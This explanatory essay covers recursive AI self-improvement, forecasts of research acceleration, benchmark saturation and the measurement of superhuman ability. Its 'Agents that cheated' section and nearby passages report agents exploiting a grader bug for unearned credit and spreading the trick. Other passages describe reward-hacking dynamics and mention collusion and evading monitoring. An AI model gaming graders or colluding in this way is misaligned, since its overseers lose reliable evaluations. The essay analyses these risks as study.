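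## How far could AI speed up its own improvement?

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI, and at one company they have probably sped up overall progress. Recursive self-improvement, the fourth path, also requires each advance to speed up research enough to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Published estimates leave open whether this would happen, largely because nobody knows how much extra AI researchers could achieve without a matching increase in experiments.

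### Three kinds of self-improvement

Genewein and colleagues classify self-improvement by what one generation of AI passes on to the next, and compare it with how people became more capable through genes, culture and cooperation.

In genetic self-improvement, an AI system passes on better code or hardware designs. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this by trial and error. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a key calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini as its language model, so it had helped to train its own successor. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and found a way to schedule jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

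Human genes change slowly, but developers can rewrite a program's code in an afternoon. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that improvements to code could matter much more for AI than genetic improvements have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an idealised self-improving program called a Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will help. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that some helpful changes have no such proof, so the machine would never make them. AlphaEvolve doesn't need proofs because it runs each new program and measures the result. This works only where someone can write a good test.

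Memetic self-improvement passes on useful output, such as a software tool, a proof or a worked solution. A later system can look it up, or developers can train a new model on it. AlphaZero is the purest example, because its learning program stayed the same and only the games it played against itself got better. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had overtaken the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating the games. Its rating then levelled off. The loop ran so quickly because every game ended in a clear result. Research rarely provides one, which is part of the Evaluation Problem.

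In cooperative self-improvement, a group specialises, which frees resources that it invests in further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with plenty of physics books. In AI, a company might spend 20% of its computing power on having general-purpose agents review code. If it trained a small specialist to do the same reviews with a tenth of the computing power, it would free 18% of its total to train specialists for other jobs. The third path, by contrast, includes groups that get larger without freeing any resources to reinvest.

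The closest real example also involves people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell as coding agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. Genewein and colleagues think today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specialising. They leave open whether cooperative self-improvement will play a major role.

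### When does progress accelerate?

A quantity that grows tenfold every year is growing exponentially, because its growth rate stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Ray Solomonoff was the first to discuss the possibility of hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI, in 1985.

Economists often model research with a formula like this:

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × R^l

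A is the level of the technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent b measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. The exponent l measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If l is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only about 52%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Toby Ord's λ measures the same effect in swarms of agents.

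While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does the research, R depends on A, because doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. When R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(l − b). Progress then accelerates if l is greater than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if l is smaller.

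Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If l is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one. If l is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. Small differences in l have enormous effects:

| l (with b = 1) | Time for a 1,000-fold increase | Time for a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 20 years | 101 years |

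With l at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years, which is what "singularity" means mathematically. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in any real system to slow long before that point, giving an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what level AI research would start to slow.

How quickly progress accelerates also depends on the gap between the exponents. If l is 0.6 and b is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and a 1,000-fold increase takes 7.5 years. Progress could therefore look undramatic for several years even if the loop is self-sustaining.

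Genewein and colleagues want researchers to develop "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict the whole curve from early data. That will be difficult, because the curves look similar at first. In the table's examples, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if progress is accelerating and 13.8 months if it is slowing, a difference that a single good or bad training run could hide.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) applies a similar test to successive generations of agents. The agents' research is self-sustaining if each generation, without human help, can improve the next by more than the generation before it did. If instead one generation adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later generation adds only 80% as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50 points.

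### Does research get harder too quickly?

The exponent b represents one of the seven bottlenecks, which is that research gets harder as a field matures. The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which compared research effort with results in several industries. Chipmakers had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but to do so they needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

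Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be much easier to add than people. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. They acknowledge that this overstates the speed, since part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more on hardware. Without that part, growth is 4.5-fold a year and the same increase takes about 23 months. Both are much faster than the chip industry, which took about four decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year.

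Bloom and colleagues' figures also give a rough estimate of l/b. Moore's law held steady, so the extra researchers must have just offset the extra difficulty. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, which puts l/b at around 5. The loop accelerates whenever l/b is above 1, so although Moore's law shows that ideas get harder to find, they don't do so nearly fast enough to stop a self-improving loop if research effort were all that mattered. However, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply a ratio of only about a third, so whether the loop would accelerate depends partly on which of these AI research resembles.

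In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence for AI software and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. The basic method is to count how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. A related model by Davidson and Tom Houlden uses values of l/b from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If values in this range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that the ratio is above 1, which would mean that AI progress speeds up rather than slows down.

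The range is so wide partly because AI companies increased their staff and computing power at the same time. This makes it hard to tell from historical data what extra researchers would have achieved without more computing power. Forecasters need to know this to predict what AI systems working as researchers could achieve.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than its inputs. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. Because the hypothesis is so extraordinary, Thorstad thinks its supporters need to provide much better evidence than they have.

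The point about chess makes an explosion less dramatic, but doesn't rule it out. On the earlier rough estimate, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4 points to Epoch's index. In the accelerating example, a doubling takes a year at the start, but three months once effective compute has grown 1,000-fold. The index would then be rising four times as fast as at the start, which is a great acceleration, though far from a 1,000-fold jump in intelligence. Thorstad's point about slow steps is a more serious problem for Genewein and colleagues, because their reply to Bloom and colleagues is based only on the number of researchers.

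### Experiments, training runs and factories

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their reply covers only the thinking part of research. AI researchers would still have to run experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers who share 10,000 chips for experiments, or 20 chips each. If it adds enough AI researchers to make the total 18 times larger, each researcher has only about one chip. Each may have even less, because the AI researchers also need chips to run on.

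If only experiments limit progress and the number of chips is fixed, extra researchers add nothing, and R in the formula stops growing. With b at 1, each doubling of A then takes twice as long as the last, whatever the value of l.

Better researchers could get more out of each experiment by picking more promising ideas, noticing sooner when a test has failed, and using small networks to predict how large ones will behave. But small tests can mislead. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a researcher who tested only the smallest networks would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

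Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a lack of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used each company's unadjusted research compute, they found that researchers and compute were substitutes, so a company could make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. They then adjusted for the growing size of the largest models, which means a full-scale experiment needs more compute every year. In that version, researchers and compute were complements, so adding researchers without adding compute would produce little extra progress. Because the same data give opposite results depending on this adjustment, they can't settle the question. The second version seems closer to how companies develop their best models, since an idea has to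 work at full scale to be useful.

Training runs also take time. In the accelerating example, the tenth doubling takes 3.4 months. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, researchers would have less than two weeks to find it. Some improvements don't need retraining, though. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* predicts that agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because they can test each change cheaply. It predicts that they will find pretraining harder to improve, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive.

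More chips would ease the shortage of experiments, and AI could help design those chips. In a simple model where the AI workforce depends on both software and hardware, the two ratios of l to b add up. If the ratio is 0.8 for software and 0.3 for hardware, neither would make progress accelerate on its own, but their sum of 1.1 would. Davidson and colleagues published a growth model in 2026 for this kind of feedback between research fields, and Genewein and colleagues recommend it for working out when automation would lead to explosive growth.

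A better chip design adds nothing to the AI workforce until a factory has made the chips. Building a new factory takes years, and Genewein and colleagues accept that developers can't speed up manufacturing arbitrarily. Hardware also faces the embodied bottleneck, since engineers have to test new materials and processes physically. Software improvements could therefore arrive in a burst, followed by a long wait for more chips. A big enough burst would still be a large change, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have a negligible effect.

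### How much AI research can AI do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have models attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts.

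The best model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't be relied on to finish three days' work. If it were equally likely to fail in each hour, it would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine hours. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also easier to score than most research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. This is a significant gap in the models' abilities, because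 designing good tests is an important part of AI research.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial that comes closer to what researchers do. The experimenters worked with people who had written two unpublished AI papers. They gave agents the papers' main questions and thousands of dollars' worth of model use, and let the agents decide how to answer them. They found that agents can't yet do this kind of research. Two papers are a very small sample, but because they were unpublished, the answers can't have been in the models' training data.

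OpenAI has data on many more real tasks, because its researchers now delegate work to agents every day. Its November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

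Doubling an agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes the task from scratch if the agent failed. At a success rate of 23%, the average task takes 2.8 hours, so the agent saves little time. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast as they would alone.

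The real gain is hard to know, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In OpenAI's September data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

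People still make most of the decisions. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in September was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have started to contribute to the part of the work that *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* predicted would be hardest for them.

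### Is overall progress faster?

Speeding up individual tasks doesn't automatically speed up AI progress. AlphaEvolve made one calculation 23% faster, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because training includes many other calculations. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress.

The same thing happens with people's work. METR's *Notes* cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, the researcher would finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. In one of the notes, Thomas Kwa argues that the true gain is plausibly more than twofold under standard economic assumptions. He could be right, because researchers who can code faster may choose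 projects that need more code. But the amount of code doesn't measure its quality, and METR also found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests.

Simple counts of activity are even harder to interpret. The Rundown AI reports that by the autumn, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. An agent that spends a night on a bad idea adds as much to this figure as one that spends the night finding a good idea. In its September report, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures. As agents take over the easiest work, the remaining tasks take up more of researchers' time and slow everything else down.

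Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed metrics for how far AI has automated AI research. These include the share of a company's research budget spent on computing instead of people, how researchers spend their time, and whether people can still oversee the work. Genewein and colleagues recommend these metrics, and some data now exists. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, as much as a very good salary, though the usage presumably costs OpenAI less.

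In a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 respondents said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This is a rough estimate, because people often judge their own productivity poorly and the trade was hypothetical.

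The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which also includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone had made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

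This surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could have missed the change because data from public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

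Even so, the estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR had no control group, so it couldn't measure how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

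The index may also exaggerate how much progress has sped up. If every tenfold increase in effective compute still added the same number of points, a 1.9-fold acceleration would mean that growth in effective compute had risen from 10-fold to almost 80-fold a year. It seems more likely that developers have got better at training for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

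Checking AI-generated results could also become a bottleneck. In October, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. Mathematicians can use proof checkers to find such mistakes, but if AI systems produced hundreds of ideas a day for improving a model, people would have to test many of them with experiments that use scarce chips.

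Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the loop may not sustain itself, because introducing agents is partly a one-off increase in research effort. In the growth formula with l and b both at 1, doubling research effort (R) immediately doubles the growth rate. But if R then stopped growing, the growth rate would fall back to its old level by the time A had doubled. The acceleration will last only if better agents keep adding enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of making further progress.

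A company could look for this by tracking whether progress keeps speeding up after its researchers stop increasing their spending on agents. So far that spending is still rising quickly, with OpenAI's median researcher going from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether METR accounted for the limits on experiments, which matter most to whether the loop can sustain itself.

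## Can progress be measured once AI surpasses people?

To improve itself repeatedly, an AI needs a way to tell whether each new version is better than the last. Researchers can already measure progress far above human level in a few fields, such as chess, but nobody has a fast and reliable measure of general ability at that level. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement.

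Most current tests depend on people, who write the questions, know the answers or judge the results. Experts can sometimes check work they couldn't have done themselves, but not quickly enough to guide a system that produces thousands of ideas a day. The definition of ASI isn't a practical test either, because applying it literally would occupy tens of thousands of experts for ten years. Genewein and colleagues concede this, and add that people who gave an ASI only mundane tasks might not recognise it, since a less capable system could write equally flawless emails.

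### How could a bad signal stall or corrupt self-improvement?

Developers improve a model by trying changes and keeping those that raise its score. A change that removes a tenth of a model's errors is harder to detect when the model makes few errors. If the model starts at 50% on a test, its score rises to 55%, and about 760 questions are enough to distinguish this gain from luck with 95% confidence. If it starts at 98%, its score rises to 98.2%, and the same confidence requires about 36,000 questions. (Both figures assume that the old and new versions make independent mistakes.) A developer with a 1,000-question test couldn't tell the smaller gain from a useless change, so progress could stall even though good ideas were still available.

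Testing many changes also makes it likely that a useless one will look like an improvement. If 1,000 changes all do nothing, but chance typically moves each score by about one point, the best of them will appear to add about three points. A loop that keeps that change will have adapted the model to the quirks of one test.

Flaws in the grader are more dangerous. If an agent stumbles on such a flaw in one attempt out of 10,000, about 0.1% of its passing answers are false on tasks it can solve honestly one time in ten. On tasks it can solve honestly one time in a million, that share rises to about 99%, even though the grader is no worse. Reinforcement learning on those answers would teach the next model to exploit the flaw more often. If that model also writes training data for its successor, the successor can inherit the fault. A grader that works well today could therefore fail on problems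 beyond human reach, because honest success becomes rare.

### How quickly do benchmarks wear out?

Older benchmarks already give developers little information about the best models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting results.

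Researchers responded by writing harder tests. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

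For a broader view, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is no larger than chance would produce. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

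These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. They replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating the results. For a test with 2,500 questions, a best score of 94% and a fifth-best score of 92%, they would count 50 questions and get an index of 0.86. Counting all 2,500 would give an index below 0.001, and the test would appear to work perfectly well. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many already have.

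Larger tests and tests written by experts held up better. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, although only four benchmarks did this. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. The index can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at a low score. Developers learn little from either, though a new method could make the second kind useful again.

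Google researchers found more room to measure progress with easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. For comparison, a model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries would get all five right 86% of the time. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

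An ASI has to outperform experts reliably, so a model that fails a test of dependability on easy questions isn't an ASI. But passing would show only that the model is as dependable as a person on those questions.

### Agents that cheated and agents that objected

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of agents prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. An automated checker decided which proofs were valid. When honest work stopped succeeding on the harder problems, one agent discovered a bug that let it get credit for problems it hadn't solved. Other agents quickly learned of the bug and used it too.

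Some agents spontaneously opposed the cheating. They pointed it out to their peers, tried to alert the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheaters or call in the experimenters.

This makes it more plausible that AI could help supervise AI, but it is a single case, and the agents could recognise the trick as cheating. They couldn't have reported a flaw that none of them understood. Whistleblowers also have to care about what the test is for, and developers would want an evaluation to establish whether an AI does. Genewein and colleagues add that AI referees would need protection against collusion and persuasion cascades.

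Swarms of agents also got around automated graders in real incidents in 2026, including one in July, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that these were isolated bugs. Testing general ability takes a lot of complicated software, and its designers check mainly for behaviour they expect. A proof checker is one of the most dependable graders, so a program that grades business plans or medical advice would probably have many more flaws for agents to exploit.

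### Four ways to test superhuman ability

Contests between AI systems don't need a human standard, because the opponent sets the difficulty. Chess programmers use them to rate programs that no person can beat. On the standard scale, a player with a 400-point lead should take about 91% of the points, whether the players are beginners or superhuman programs. But a rating compares a system only with its opponents, and they may share its weaknesses. KataGo, an open-source Go program, became superhuman by playing against itself. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported training a program that beat it in more than 97% of games by leading it into positions it misjudged. People could learn the strategy too. Contests also need a winner, and it isn't clear what a superhuman test of cooperation would look like.

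Developers could instead have one AI write problems for others, and reward it for finding a small set that separates strong agents from weak ones. This works best when a problem is much harder to solve than to check. For example, an AI can multiply two large prime numbers and ask another to recover them from the product, which takes one multiplication to check. Most work has no such check, so an AI would have to judge the answers, and today's models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people. They also failed to design any useful tests when METR asked them to. The AI writing the problems could also earn its reward with questions about obscure trivia, which can separate two models without showing which is more intelligent.

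Compression tests come from the same theory as the Legg-Hutter score. SuperARC, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), generates tasks at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity and tests whether a model can find the pattern and predict what comes next. If a 200-bit program produced a million-bit sequence, a model that worked out the program could describe the sequence in about 200 bits, while one that found no pattern would need all million. A computer can generate and mark such tasks without limit, which makes this the best of the four proposals at avoiding saturation.

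A question with low complexity can still be unfair. A short program can encrypt its output with a secret key, and if the encryption is sound, an ordinary model and a superintelligence will both fail to find the pattern. Whoever sets the question also can't generally prove that no shorter program would produce the same sequence. More importantly, skill at finding hidden programs may have little to do with practical work such as running a hospital. A developer who trained models on these tasks could raise their scores without making them better at anything else.

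The last proposal is to give AI systems an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress, and count what they achieve. Success would be valuable in itself, and the task can't run out. But useful feedback is rare. If one version of an AI makes one major discovery a year on average and another makes two, a developer would have to watch both for more than 11 years to tell them apart with 95% confidence. Running 100 copies of each would cut the time to about six weeks, but only if the copies worked on different things and people could quickly confirm which discoveries were real.

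A developer could make cheating harder by using all four, since a trick that wins a contest probably won't help with encrypted sequences or cancer research. But somebody would still have to choose the contests, problems and goals, and decide how much each one counts towards *general* intelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated a much simpler measure: log-perplexity, or loss, the average error per token that pretraining reduces. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using it to compare developers' models and to help set limits on the models' capabilities. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it.

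Pachocki also published OpenAI's own log-perplexities, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the middle of that range in about five months.

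Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining why they make a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

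Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards the kind of training that depends most on reliable graders.

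Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models each have a total error of 1,300 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Measuring error per character would fix this. The companies would also need to test on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

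Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. It has an advantage over training compute, which misses gains from better algorithms and data. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each to train.

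### Does human text stop being a useful test?

Genewein and colleagues go further than Kaplan and expect that measuring prediction error on human-written data won't usefully distinguish superhuman systems. Taken literally, this is probably wrong, because predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this argument in 2023. For example, scientists learn the result they report in a paper by running an experiment, but a model has to predict it from the paper's description of the experiment. Similarly, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factorise the product to predict them. A superhuman scientist would therefore have a lower prediction error than a merely good one, even on text that people wrote.

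The evidence so far also counts against the claim. Loss on OpenAI's test text fell faster in 2026, when the company's models were producing mathematics that people had failed to find. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model improved substantially on both loss and the company's capability index. But none of these systems is superhuman in general, so the claim remains untested for systems that are. OpenAI's test text is also code from its own codebase. If AI agents wrote part of it, a model could predict it better by resembling those agents, without being more intelligent.

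Prediction error also can't fall below the text's entropy, or inherent unpredictability, according to *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). Near that limit, large differences in ability could barely change the average error. If one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult insight, and a better model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%, the average error falls by only 0.00045. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was nearly 180 times as large. With enough text, researchers could detect the change, but they couldn't tell from the average whether the model had gained scientific insight or become slightly better at predicting commas.

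*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* gives a related reason for caution. It proves that if a compact transformer predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity despite making a mistake. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects more broadly that scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. It compares prediction error to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in proportion to it.

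A weaker version of Genewein and colleagues' claim is therefore easier to defend. Human text can probably still be used to rank superhuman predictors for some time, but the ranking will become a poorer and poorer guide to what a finished system can do. Kaplan recommends also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last measure looks as if it could work at any level of intelligence. But METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic largely from an index of benchmark scores, so METR would need another way to measure progress if those benchmarks saturated.

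## Could safety failures or a deliberate slowdown halt progress?

Genewein and colleagues assume that people will solve alignment well enough, even for systems beyond AGI, so that they can focus on technology. They stress that this is a big assumption and may not hold. They also point out that developers can't make full use of an unsafe system for research, so unsolved alignment problems could hold back capabilities.

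This effect depends on how much checking the work needs. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours and an AI one hour. A company that trusts the AI works eight times as fast. If someone has to spend four hours making sure the AI hasn't planted a flaw in the code, the work goes only 1.6 times as fast. An AI that finished in a minute would raise that only to about twice as fast, so a company gains little from speeding up a model it can't trust.

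Genewein and colleagues don't count alignment among their seven bottlenecks. Their table mentions it only as part of the Evaluation Problem, and lists accidents among the causes of a deliberate slowdown.

### Can a map of superintelligence leave alignment out?

ArXivIQ's reviewer called the assumption highly optimistic. A harsher critic could add that nobody has shown that people can control a system far more capable than themselves. If they can't, the paths lead to outcomes few people would choose. Taking alignment for granted also tends to make people overrate the fastest path, recursive self-improvement. That path needs the most trust, because AI systems would shape their successors with little supervision. A new training method needs less, because people can design and test it themselves.

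The case for separating the questions rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, researchers can study how capable AI might become without knowing what its goals will be. Safety researchers also need an estimate of that capability, because without one they can't tell how strong their methods must be.

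Treating alignment as a separate question works well for exploring what is possible, but less well for predicting when it will happen. If companies hold back systems they can't trust, progress will be slower than a forecast that ignores alignment predicts. If they use those systems anyway, the forecast may be about right, but the outcome could be much worse.

### DeepMind's own safety plan

In April 2025, DeepMind published a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues. Axios summarised it as a warning that safety planning can't wait (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). Legg, Dafoe and Samuel Albanie worked on both the safety plan and "From AGI to ASI".

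Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of risk. People might misuse AI, a misaligned AI might knowingly act against its developers' wishes, or an AI might cause harm by mistake. The fourth kind, structural risk, comes from conflicting incentives among countries, companies or AI systems (Fortune, 2025). Their paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

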